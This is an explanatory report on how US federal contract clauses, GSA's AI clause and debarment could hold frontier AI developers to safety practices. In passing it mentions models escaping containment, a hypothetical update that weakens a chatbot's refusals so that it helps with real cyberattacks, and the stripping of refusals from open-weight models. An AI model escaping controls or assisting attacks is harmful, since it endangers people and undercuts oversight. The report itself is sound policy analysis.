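# Federal contract clauses and debarment as means of holding frontier AI developers to safety practices

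## How does the US government buy AI, and which safety practices could a purchase affect?

The US government buys more goods and services than any other entity in the world, and it requires its contractors to accept clauses on cybersecurity, labour standards, business ethics and foreign-made equipment. A company that breaks them can lose the contract, owe damages, or face debarment, an exclusion from new federal awards that usually lasts no more than three years. Federal agencies now buy chatbots and other AI systems too, often under the same rules. This may give the government leverage over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and it could try to use that leverage without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. How much leverage it has depends on how federal purchases work in practice.

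### The rulebook and the officials who apply it

Most executive agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a single rulebook that took effect in 1984. Before then, defence and civilian agencies followed separate regulations, and in 1972 a commission created by Congress complained of a "burdensome mass and maze" of rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* (2025). Parts 1 to 51 cover how officials should plan a purchase, run a competition, judge a supplier and manage a contract. Part 52 holds the standard clauses that officials copy into contracts, and Part 53 holds forms.

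The FAR governs agencies directly and companies only through their contracts. A supplier must meet the terms of its contract, although courts sometimes read in a mandatory clause that the contract omits. A new AI safety rule in the FAR would therefore not directly bind a developer until it became part of a contract, and amendments generally apply only to contracts signed after they take effect.

The FAR Council writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its members are the Secretary of Defense, the heads of NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), and the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy, who chairs the council and works within the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies also issue their own supplements. The Defense Department has a long one, and GSA, which runs shared contracts that other agencies order from, has a supplement and has drafted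 an AI clause. A supplement can add duties that meet an agency's particular needs, but it cannot contradict the FAR unless a law or an approved exception permits it.

Under the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 1 (2025), only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government, each within the limits of a written appointment. Even if a cabinet secretary wants an AI supplier to follow a safety practice, the supplier has no added obligation until a contracting officer puts the requirement into a contract. Contracting officers may assume that a practice is allowed if it serves the government's interests, the FAR does not address it, and no law, executive order or other regulation prohibits it. This gives them some room to negotiate a safety term that no regulation mentions.

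### One chatbot, from solicitation to closeout

When a department wants a chatbot for its employees, its staff define the need and research the market, and the contracting officer looks for an existing contract to order from. Rules that the FAR Council proposed in June 2026 would set the order of that search. According to the law firm Schwabe, buyers would look first for commercial products on governmentwide contracts, then for other commercial products, and last for custom work. An off-the-shelf chatbot will usually fall in the first category, so the terms of GSA's shared contracts are unusually important for AI.

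If no existing contract fits, the contracting officer issues a solicitation, a document that sets out what the government needs and the clauses the winner must accept. This is the government's best chance to include a safety duty, because adding one to a signed contract usually means offering the supplier something in return.

A purchase can also involve certifications, which are formal statements of fact or compliance that carry legal penalties if the company knows them to be false. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), the proposed rules would keep statements about the company as a whole in the government's central supplier register and move statements about a particular purchase into the solicitation. A developer's statement that it tests all its models would therefore belong in the register, and a statement about the chatbot on offer would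 belong in the solicitation. Neither certification would be easy to add, because a statute restricts which certifications the FAR may require.

Before the award, the contracting officer must make a responsibility determination, a finding that the company is fit to receive the contract. Part 9 of the FAR sets the standards, and the officer also checks the register for exclusions. A company that another official has suspended or debarred will not get the contract, except in rare cases.

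The clauses become binding once both sides sign. The contracting officer is then responsible for making sure the supplier complies, often with help from a representative who monitors the work but cannot change the terms. Appointing a representative is optional for a firm fixed-price contract, the natural form for a software subscription, so an agency could have a carefully written safety clause and no one specifically assigned to monitor compliance with it.

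If the supplier falls short, the contracting officer can demand a fix through a cure notice, or ask through a show-cause notice why the government should not end the contract. The government may then terminate for default. It can also terminate for convenience, without any breach, whenever that is in its interest, but it then owes the supplier a settlement. An agency can therefore easily leave a developer whose conduct worries it, though leaving does not make the developer change that conduct.

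At the payment stage, the government can also use the False Claims Act. Each invoice is a claim for federal money, and a company that knowingly submits a false one can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. At closeout, officials settle the last payments and record how the supplier performed. Contracting officers can consult that record when the company bids again.

Debarment is a separate process from the purchase. A suspending and debarring official, who need not have been involved in the purchase, can open a case before, during or after the contract, and the decision applies to future awards. Of these tools, debarment is the most directly concerned with the company rather than a particular contract.

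### How frontier models reach an agency

The account so far assumes that the department buys from the company that trained the model. In that case the developer signs the contract, makes the certifications and goes through the responsibility determination itself.

The government often buys a developer's AI through another company. A reseller may hold the governmentwide contract and supply licences for the developer's chatbot, or a cloud provider may offer the model alongside its computing and storage services, as Amazon and Microsoft do with models that other companies trained. In both cases the intermediary is the prime contractor, meaning it holds the contract with the government, and the developer is its supplier. A clause applies to the developer only if the prime contractor passes it on, which is called flow-down. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government cannot directly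 enforce such terms against the subcontractor.

An agency can also buy a model as part of another product. A coding assistant or document-review tool may run on a frontier model that the agency didn't choose, and the vendor may switch to a different developer's model during the contract. The agency's market research and fitness check will then have focused on the vendor rather than the model's developer.

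Some agencies may also use an "other transaction", a type of agreement for developing prototypes to which the FAR does not apply. The agency and the developer negotiate the terms, so officials can ask for nearly any safety commitment, but no standard FAR clause adds one by default if they don't.

### A rulebook in the middle of a rewrite

Anyone who wants to add AI safety requirements to the FAR in late 2026 has to work with a text that is still changing. Executive Order 14275 of April 2025 gave the FAR Council 180 days to cut the regulation back, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*. Without waiting for formal rulemaking, the Council published rewritten parts as model text, starting on 2 May 2025 according to the *FAR Overhaul* deviation guide, and expected agencies to adopt each part within 30 days.

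Agencies adopted the text through class deviations, which are authorised departures from acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts. For example, the Department of Homeland Security's deviation for Part 1 covers all the department's procurements and directs its contracting officers to follow the model text instead of the version in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Formal rulemaking began more than a year later, on 23 June 2026, when the Council proposed revisions to 20 parts. Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) found that these went well beyond the deviations. The Council proposed revisions to 16 more parts on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October. By then it had begun eight of twelve planned rulemakings but had given no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Kevin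 Rhodes, who led the effort as procurement administrator, has stayed on in a limited role to help complete it, according to Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026). The Council does not appear to have issued any final rule by early December 2026, although the goal was the end of the year. For now, some contracts follow the original FAR and others follow the deviations. In *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, Wiley expects the final rules to add another group.

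The FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* FAQs describe a policy of removing most text that no statute or executive order requires, unless it is essential to sound procurement. A new AI safety clause would have to meet the same test. The old FAR also listed "fulfilling public policy objectives" among the standards for the whole system. Part 1 of the overhauled FAR omits this from its guiding principles, which favour commercial products over "Government-unique solutions". These changes do not forbid a safety clause, but its supporters can no longer cite the public policy standard, and a developer could easily object that other customers do not ask for such a clause.

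The deviations also show how fast the government can change its contract terms. An ordinary FAR amendment needs a published proposal, at least 30 days for comments and usually 60 days before it takes effect, and the whole process takes months or years. A class deviation needs the agency head's authorisation and, in most cases, the FAR Council's approval. The Council has five business days to answer, or 24 hours if the request is urgent. If it misses the deadline, the agency may go ahead. An administration that wanted a testing clause in its AI contracts could have one in new solicitations within weeks.

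The next administration could remove the clause just as quickly. A deviation lasts until someone rescinds it or it becomes part of the regulation, and the deviation rules in Part 1 do not call for public comment before an agency head withdraws one. Contracts already signed would keep the clause until the parties modified them, but the government could stop enforcing it. A clause that has gone through full rulemaking is harder to remove, though not by as much as it used to be. The proposed rules include a sunset process, which OMB describes as a public review of the rules at least every four years. Requirements not based on a statute or an executive order could expire at each review, but a duty that Congress wrote into law would not.

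### What a purchase covers

Whichever version of the FAR applies, a contract is about something that the government receives. The FAR defines acquisition as obtaining supplies or services by contract, with appropriated funds, for the use of the federal government. Duties that concern the AI system delivered, and the data it handles, fit that definition easily. They are product-level terms. Developer-level practices are things a company does across its whole business, whether or not a federal customer is involved. The same safety concern can appear in both forms:

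| Concern | Product-level term | Developer-level practice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The chatbot must pass the agency's accuracy and security tests before the agency accepts it. | The developer tests every new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, before releasing it. |
| Incident reporting | The supplier reports any breach that exposes the agency's data within 72 hours. | The developer reports serious incidents involving any of its models, including models the agency never bought. |
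| Containment | The supplier keeps the agency's data inside an approved computing environment. | The developer keeps unreleased models inside controlled networks and protects their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. |

Procurement law has established tools for enforcing the practices in the product-level column. An official can inspect what arrives, reject it, withhold payment or end the contract. These tools are poorly suited to the developer-level column, which covers most of what people worry about with frontier AI. No agency has accepted or paid for an unreleased model as a deliverable, and the contracting officer ordinarily has no reason to ask where it runs. If the model escapes its controls or a rival steals it, the harm may fall on people who have nothing to do with the contract, while the agency's chatbot still works as promised.

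The security rules in the 2026 proposals are limited in the same way. Hogan Lovells reports that contractors would have to protect only the sensitive government information that the contract identifies. The supply-chain rules would require a "reasonable inquiry" into banned equipment and suppliers, but the proposal states that a company would not have to commission an audit or gather information it does not already have. A safety regime for frontier developers would probably need to require both audits and the gathering of new information.

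The two columns overlap in places. A developer's pre-release tests on the model an agency is about to buy are also evidence about the product, so a contracting officer can reasonably ask for the results. Incident reporting partly overlaps too, since a flaw that surfaces with a private customer may also be present in the government's copy. Containment of unreleased models overlaps least, because the government has bought nothing the duty could apply to.

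Procurement rules can cover a whole company. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the contract. However, Congress wrote that ban into statute, and it concerns equipment that a company can list and remove. Pre-release testing and containment, by contrast, require continuing judgement about systems that only the developer can see.

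## What can a contract clause require of an AI supplier?

Since 19 October 2026, GSA contracting officers have had to include an AI clause in new contracts for chatbots, AI agents and similar products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called an early draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what contractors owe the government when they use AI in its contracts. GSA published two drafts of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, before issuing a final text, and dropped or softened several duties after suppliers objected. The final text is the best available evidence of what the government can require of an AI company through an ordinary contract term.

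### How a clause binds a supplier

Each standard clause comes with an instruction on when a contracting officer must insert it. According to *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a new GSA clause applies to solicitations that GSA issues on or after the clause's effective date. An officer may also add it to an older solicitation if the contract is awarded after that date, or to an existing contract if the supplier gets something in return.

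AI companies normally sell under their own terms of service and usage policies. GSA's standard terms for commercial purchases determine which document prevails when these conflict with the rest of the contract. The schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the government is buying, comes first. Several mandatory government terms come next, followed by the vendor's licence agreement as GSA has amended it. The specification comes last. A conflicting term in the vendor's licence could therefore override a safety requirement that appears only in the specification.

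GSA avoided that problem in its first draft by treating the AI clause as part of the schedule. The final clause also overrides conflicting company policies, terms of service and click-through agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

GSA's standard terms also limit what a vendor can do after signing. The vendor can revise its licence on its own only if the change is not material. If it believes an agency is breaking the licence, it cannot suspend the agency's rights unless the contract allows that. It must keep performing and pursue a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, the statute that governs disputes between contractors and the government. A developer that normally cuts off customers who misuse its model therefore gives up some control. However, these terms deal with the wording of the licence, and a developer can change how its model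 behaves without revising the licence.

When the developer is not the prime contractor, the clause binds it only if the clause is included in its subcontract, which is called flow-down. The prime contractor still answers to the government if the developer fails to comply.

### What follows a breach

The FAR's standard clause for commercial purchases sets out the ordinary remedies, and GSA's version leaves its termination paragraphs unchanged. An agency can refuse a product or service that does not meet the contract. It can also require the supplier to repair or replace the product, or perform the service again, at no extra charge. If that is impossible, it can seek a lower price. Under GSA's terms, payment is due ten days after a proper invoice or acceptance, whichever is later. Refusing acceptance therefore delays payment, though an agency that has already paid for a year's subscription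 has little left to withhold.

Before terminating a contract for cause, the contracting officer must send the supplier a cure notice, unless the failure is late delivery. The notice normally gives the supplier at least ten days to fix the problem. After termination, the government owes nothing for items it has not accepted and can claim its losses, typically the extra cost of a replacement. The termination also goes on the supplier's performance record.

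After a termination for convenience, the supplier receives the share of the price that matches the work it has done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If a supplier successfully challenges a termination for cause, the government must treat it as one for convenience. These details may change, because the FAR Council's first proposed rules of 2026 covered terminations, according to Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations*.

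These remedies suit a late or defective product better than a safety lapse. Suppose a supplier fails to report that an update has made its chatbot more willing to help with cyberattacks. If no one at the agency asks for such help, the agency may have no loss it can put a price on, so it would recover little in damages. The threat of termination is stronger, but terminating the contract would also take the chatbot away from the agency's staff.

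### The White House policies behind the clause

Much of the clause carries out policies the White House had already set for agencies. In April 2025 its budget office, OMB, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. GSA's first draft of the clause took its definition of American AI systems from M-25-22. The draft also required suppliers to provide the information agencies need for the impact assessments in M-25-21. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* also traced the draft's ban on training models with government data to M-25-22.

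Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, went further in specifying how models must behave. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles": truthfulness in answering factual questions, and ideological neutrality. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor did not comply and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the order directs the agency to charge the vendor for decommissioning its model. OMB gave agencies further guidance on the principles in December 2025.

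GSA needed a contract clause to pass these duties on to suppliers. The order is also a precedent for using federal purchases to influence how developers train their models. However, it addresses accuracy and political slant but not dangerous capabilities.

### March 2026: any lawful purpose

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 and asked for comments within two weeks, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). It planned to add the clause to every new and existing contract under the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies order commercial products and services.

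GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" without defining how central the AI had to be. Jenner & Block, in *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), read it as also covering AI that a contractor used in its work. Under that reading, a consultancy that drafted its reports with a chatbot could have had to comply.

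GSA's draft placed many duties on "service providers", companies that provide, operate or license the AI system but are not party to the contract. A frontier developer selling through a reseller would have been a service provider. The draft made the prime contractor responsible for the service provider's compliance, even though a reseller has little say over how a developer runs its business.

The terms on use were the most controversial for developers with safety policies. The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights. Developers could presumably have kept refusals trained into the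 model, but not separate filters or usage restrictions that conflicted with these terms. The draft came out while the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic over a similar demand.

The same draft required suppliers to report changes that reduced "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage", but GSA also wanted to stop suppliers from using some of their safeguards to limit the government.

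The terms also limited contractors to American AI and banned foreign components. Contractors had to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours and then give daily updates. They also had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, which included not favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". A contractor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would owe reasonable decommissioning costs, with no upper limit.

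*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment on the draft clause by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that several serious deficiencies would undermine both the clause's aims and President Trump's wider AI policy. GSA delayed the rollout, extended the comment period to 3 April and rewrote the text.

### June 2026: duties by role

GSA published the second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. It changed the title to refer to safeguarding data within large language models rather than safeguarding AI systems. Venable (2026) doubted that this changed much, because the draft still gave GSA considerable control over the systems themselves.

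GSA narrowed the clause's scope so that it would apply when a language model processed government data under a GSA contract. Alston & Bird noted that this still included major governmentwide contracts such as the Federal Supply Schedule and OASIS+, which agencies use to buy professional services.

The terms on use changed most in GSA's revised proposal. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA removed the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes in the contract or order and the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. This left developers more room to keep their ordinary safeguards, as long as these did not conflict with the agreed work.

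GSA also replaced the broad category of service providers with four roles: developer, service provider, integrator and operator. Holland & Knight (2026) described separate flow-down terms for each. This version would have reached frontier developers most directly, because the company that trained the model would have had duties written for developers even if another company sold the product.

The absolute ban on foreign AI became a duty to "maximize" the use of systems that met certain criteria. According to Holland & Knight, the criteria required that a US company subject to US law develop and run the model, and that no foreign government be able to compel disclosure of government data. The clause treated incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, more flexibly. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) also reported a cap on decommissioning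 costs, protection for trade secrets, and a requirement for written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause.

The revision did not satisfy industry. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and Palantir asked it to withdraw the proposal. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, which concerned the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. These developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and may not know that a contractor is using them.

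Suppliers also disagreed about who should carry the duties. The software industry group BSA wanted GSA to limit the clause to model developers, because companies that provide services based on someone else's model often could not comply. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised the related objection that most contractors do not control the model. Nvidia, which publishes its own models, argued the reverse: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

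Civil-society groups focused on the political terms. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn listed the unbiased AI principles among their main concerns.

### October 2026: duties follow the data

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation on 28 September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from 19 October. Wiley reported that GSA planned to add the clause to schedule contracts on 6 November, in a round of amendments called Refresh 34. Schedule holders normally have to accept such an amendment, so the clause may bind some of them later than others. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment but had set no dates when it issued the text.

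The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, such as a chatbot, an AI agent or an AI-enabled document tool. Government data must also go into the model or come out of it. Wiley calls the clause "self-deleting" because it is removed from a contract that doesn't meet these conditions. A contractor's purely internal use of AI is therefore usually exempt, which addresses one of the main objections to the March draft.

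GSA came closer to Nvidia's position on flow-down than to BSA's. It removed the four role definitions and defined a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. The prime contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model.

This makes sense for protecting data, but it makes the clause less effective at reaching frontier developers. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's prompts, the developer would probably fall outside the definition, even though it trained the model and decided what the model should refuse. The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but it can demonstrate compliance through their attestations and records of its own checks, neither of which requires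 it to inspect the developer's safety practices.

The final text sets several deadlines, which Wiley, Will and Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, describe:

| Event | What the contractor must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor or a supplier materially violates the clause. | Notify the contracting officer. | Within 72 hours |
| A material change weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases output bias, or makes the model less capable or truthful. | Notify the government of the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. | Within seven calendar days of identifying the change |
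| The contractor plans to retire or replace a model. | Make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side. | At least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one |
| Another company decides to retire the model. | Pass on that company's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor. | Notice within five business days; access as soon as the successor is available |

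The government may run automated tests on the model in the form its employees use. It can test for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the necessary tools, which is weaker than the March requirement to provide them. The right to test is useful because a developer's published results may come from a model with different settings or filters. But the right covers only the product the agency uses, and an agency without its own tests and qualified staff will gain little from it.

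GSA also strengthened the government's right to stop using a model. Under the earlier drafts, the government could suspend use until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. It can now suspend use "at any time", with no stated requirement to show a fault first.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the actions, data sources and human access that the system records. GSA acknowledges in the clause that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An agency could use it to find out which files an agent opened, but not why it opened them.

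If the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap gives small resellers some certainty about an otherwise unpredictable cost. For a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue, the payment itself would be a weak deterrent.

GSA settled the dispute over open-source AI by distinguishing fully open models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public, from open-weight models, whose training code and data remain private. Prime contractors do not have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for fully open models or other open-source components. This exemption does not cover open-weight models, which include most of the well-known models that people call open. The distinction concerns who made a model and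 who might influence it, and does not address the risk that anyone who downloads published weights can train the model to stop refusing requests.

GSA has removed most of the clause's language on unbiased AI, including the list of principles. The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. This requirement is the closest the clause comes to regulating how a developer builds a model, because it mentions training. The government can still request documents about the unbiased AI principles.

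Reactions were mostly favourable. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA had adopted a test similar to one she proposed for identifying sensitive information about how the government uses AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording left less room for political misuse, but warned that officials could still try to use it to pressure vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still expected some terms to discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

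### An example: a vendor weakens a refusal

Suppose an agency uses a chatbot that refuses to write code for breaking into computer networks. On 1 March 2027 the developer releases an update meant to stop the chatbot from refusing harmless requests. On 8 March the developer's staff discover that the chatbot now also helps with some real attacks.

If the developer holds the contract, it has until 15 March to notify the government. It must explain what changed and why, how it evaluated the change and what negative effects it found. It does not need the agency's permission. By the deadline, the agency may already have used the weaker model for two weeks. If the update counts as a new version of the model, the developer should also have made reasonable efforts to let the agency try it for at least 15 days before the switch. Missing the 15 March deadline could be a material violation, which the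 developer would have to report within another 72 hours.

The developer has considerable discretion over whether this process starts. It makes the first judgement about whether the change is material, and it might decide that the update merely corrected excessive caution. The seven days start only when the developer identifies the change, and the notice duty does not require it to look for weakened safeguards, so a developer that tests its updates less thoroughly may have less to report.

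A reseller that holds the contract owes the notice but will usually depend on the developer for the information. The clause should flow down to a developer that handles government data. Otherwise, the developer owes the reseller only what their commercial agreement requires, and the agency may first learn of the change from its own tests or a public release note.

Once the agency learns of the change, it can suspend the chatbot immediately, test it, and ask the supplier for the old version or an extra filter. It can also terminate for convenience. Termination for cause is harder because, if the notice arrived on time, the weaker refusal is probably not a breach unless the order specified what the model must refuse. A late or missing notice would justify a cure notice, but the supplier might cure that failure just by sending the information. The clause gives the agency no right to make the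 developer restore the refusal for its other customers.

### Developer-level practices outside the clause

A developer could comply fully with clause 552.239-7001 without doing any of the following:

- testing new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them or using them internally
- setting risk limits in advance, and delaying or withholding a model that exceeds them
- protecting the weights of its general-purpose models from theft
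- keeping unreleased models inside controlled networks and monitoring what they do there
- reporting serious incidents that involve other customers, or models the government has not bought
- giving independent evaluators access to its models before release
- maintaining safeguards for members of the public who use the same model
- protecting employees who report safety problems

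## Can the government set conditions on a contractor's wider conduct, and has it worked?

Since 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt barred defence contractors from discriminating by race, presidents have used contracts to change how companies run their businesses. Later presidents used them to influence prices, wages and vaccination. A president who wanted frontier developers to test or contain models that no agency buys would probably rely on the same power. Courts have upheld some of the presidents' conditions and blocked others. The equal employment programme lasted long enough for economists to measure whether it changed what contractors did.

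### The president's power over procurement

The government's power to set conditions on a contractor's wider conduct comes mainly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. The Act lets the president prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry it out, and its stated aim is an "economical and efficient system" of procurement. It does not list the policies that qualify, so courts have had to decide how far the power extends.

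The leading case is *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC decided by six votes to three. President Carter had set voluntary wage and price standards for the whole economy to slow inflation. A company met them if it kept its price increases half a percentage point below its recent average and its pay rises to 7% a year. Carter then required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they complied, and an agency could end the contract of one that did not. Officials expected the programme to cover about $50 billion of purchases.

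Labour unions sued, arguing that Congress had never given the president this authority. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright disagreed. He read "economy" and "efficiency" to include quality, suitability and availability as well as price, and found that the programme had a "sufficiently close nexus" to those goals. Contractors that restrained their prices would charge the government less, he reasoned, and lower inflation would reduce its costs later. Wright accepted that an agency might sometimes have to reject the lowest bidder, but found it reasonable to expect larger savings elsewhere. He also warned that the ruling did not "write a blank check" for the president.

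Kahn helps the case for a company-wide AI condition because Carter's standards covered a company's prices and pay across its whole business. But the link between those standards and government savings was unusually direct.

The link was less direct in the discrimination cases. In 1971 another appeals court upheld an order that required construction contractors to plan for hiring minority workers. Wright recounted the court's reasoning that suppliers who excluded available workers would, over time, raise the government's costs and delay its projects. In a later legal opinion, the Justice Department observed that every court to consider the question had found the president's authority broad.

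Two other rulings set limits that matter for AI. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, refused to let the government apply its equal employment rules to insurers that sold workers' compensation policies to contractors, because the insurers' hiring had too remote an effect on the price of federal contracts. A frontier developer whose model sits inside another company's product could make a similar argument. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the Washington court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because federal labour law allowed employers to do so. A procurement policy therefore cannot take away a right that another federal statute protects.

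### Vaccines, wages and union agreements

President Biden tested the power again in September 2021 with an order that required contractors' employees to have Covid-19 vaccinations if they worked on federal contracts or alongside people who did. The government argued that vaccination would reduce absences and make contractors more efficient. Biden also raised the minimum wage for workers on federal contracts to $15 an hour from January 2022, on the theory that better pay would improve productivity and reduce staff turnover. The appeals courts disagreed about both orders:

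| Appeals court | Vaccine mandate | $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Blocked it in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) | Upheld it in *Texas v. Trump* (2025) |
| Sixth Circuit | Blocked it in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) | No ruling |
| Ninth Circuit | Upheld it in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), then vacated the decision as moot | Found it beyond the president's power in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024) |
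| Tenth Circuit | No ruling | Refused to block it in *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024) |
| Eleventh Circuit | Blocked it for the plaintiffs in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) | No ruling |

The Sixth Circuit blocked the vaccine mandate because it held that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing system, not that of the companies it buys from. The Fifth Circuit, which also blocked the mandate, worried that the government's theory had no obvious limit and that a president could use it to require contractors' employees to lose weight. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of great economic or political significance.

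The Fifth Circuit nevertheless upheld the minimum wage just over two years later. This may be because the court had distinguished the vaccine mandate from earlier orders closely linked to "the ordinary hiring, firing, and management of labor". Wages fit that description, while vaccination also affects employees' lives outside work. The Ninth Circuit read the Act more narrowly in its own wage case. It treated the words "economical and efficient" as a statement of purpose that gave the president no power by itself. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. Biden revoked the vaccine order in 2023, and President Trump revoked the wage order in 2025.

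Judges began examining Procurement Act policies more closely after the vaccine mandate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eleventh Cir. to Weigh Trump Defense of Biden Project Labor Rule*, but they have not ruled against all of them. In April 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, which had ruled against the vaccine mandate, refused to block another Biden order, which the Trump administration had kept. The order requires companies on federal construction projects worth at least $35 million to sign project labour agreements, which are agreements with unions that set pay and working conditions for the whole project. The court held that the president has broad discretion and that the order clearly had the required link to managing labour, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule* (2026). One of the three judges wanted to limit that reasoning to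 the arguments made by the builders challenging the order. In June the builders asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360.

The order survived partly because of its exceptions. A senior official can waive the requirement for a contract if the agreement would not improve economy and efficiency, would leave too few bidders, or would conflict with other law. In *Associated Builders and Contractors Florida First Coast Chapter v. General Services Administration* (2026), Chief Judge William Pryor explained that the builders were challenging the whole order and so had to show that no application of it could be lawful. They could not, because an agency that used the exceptions properly would comply with the Competition in Contracting Act, which requires full and open competition and allows restrictive conditions only to the extent an agency needs them.

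Companies have had more success challenging individual solicitations. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Union Contracting Order Suffers Legal Setbacks But Endures* describes successful protests in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over individual purchases. An AI condition with a waiver process could therefore survive a challenge to the whole policy but still fail in an individual purchase if the agency could not explain why it needed the condition.

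These cases make an AI safety condition harder to justify. Rules on how a company trains, tests and stores its models have little to do with the ordinary management of labour, so the government could not use the most reliable recent argument for a presidential order. It would have to rely on Kahn's broader point that efficient purchasing includes the quality and suitability of what the government buys.

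### Public comment, commercial terms and free speech

Even if the president has the authority, officials have to follow the right procedure. They normally have to seek public comment before adopting a procurement policy with a significant effect or cost for contractors, with a temporary exception for urgent circumstances. The FAR Council has recently put government-wide changes into contracts much faster through class deviations. A group of states argues that this is unlawful because the FAR allows deviations only to meet an individual agency's specific needs. If the states win, the government could still adopt a safety condition for all agencies, but probably not within weeks. The objection is weaker against GSA's AI clause, because GSA took comments on two drafts and wrote the clause for its own contracts.

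The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 also protects suppliers of ordinary commercial products. It directed the government to limit the clauses in commercial contracts, as far as practicable, to those that reflect standard commercial practice or carry out a law or executive order that applies to commercial purchases. An unusual AI testing duty could conflict with this rule. A contracting officer would have a much better basis for adding one if an executive order expressly covered commercial products.

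Several frontier developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results, so the practice is fairly common and arguably standard, even though few customers write it into a contract. It would be harder to argue that customers normally control how a developer handles models they are not buying.

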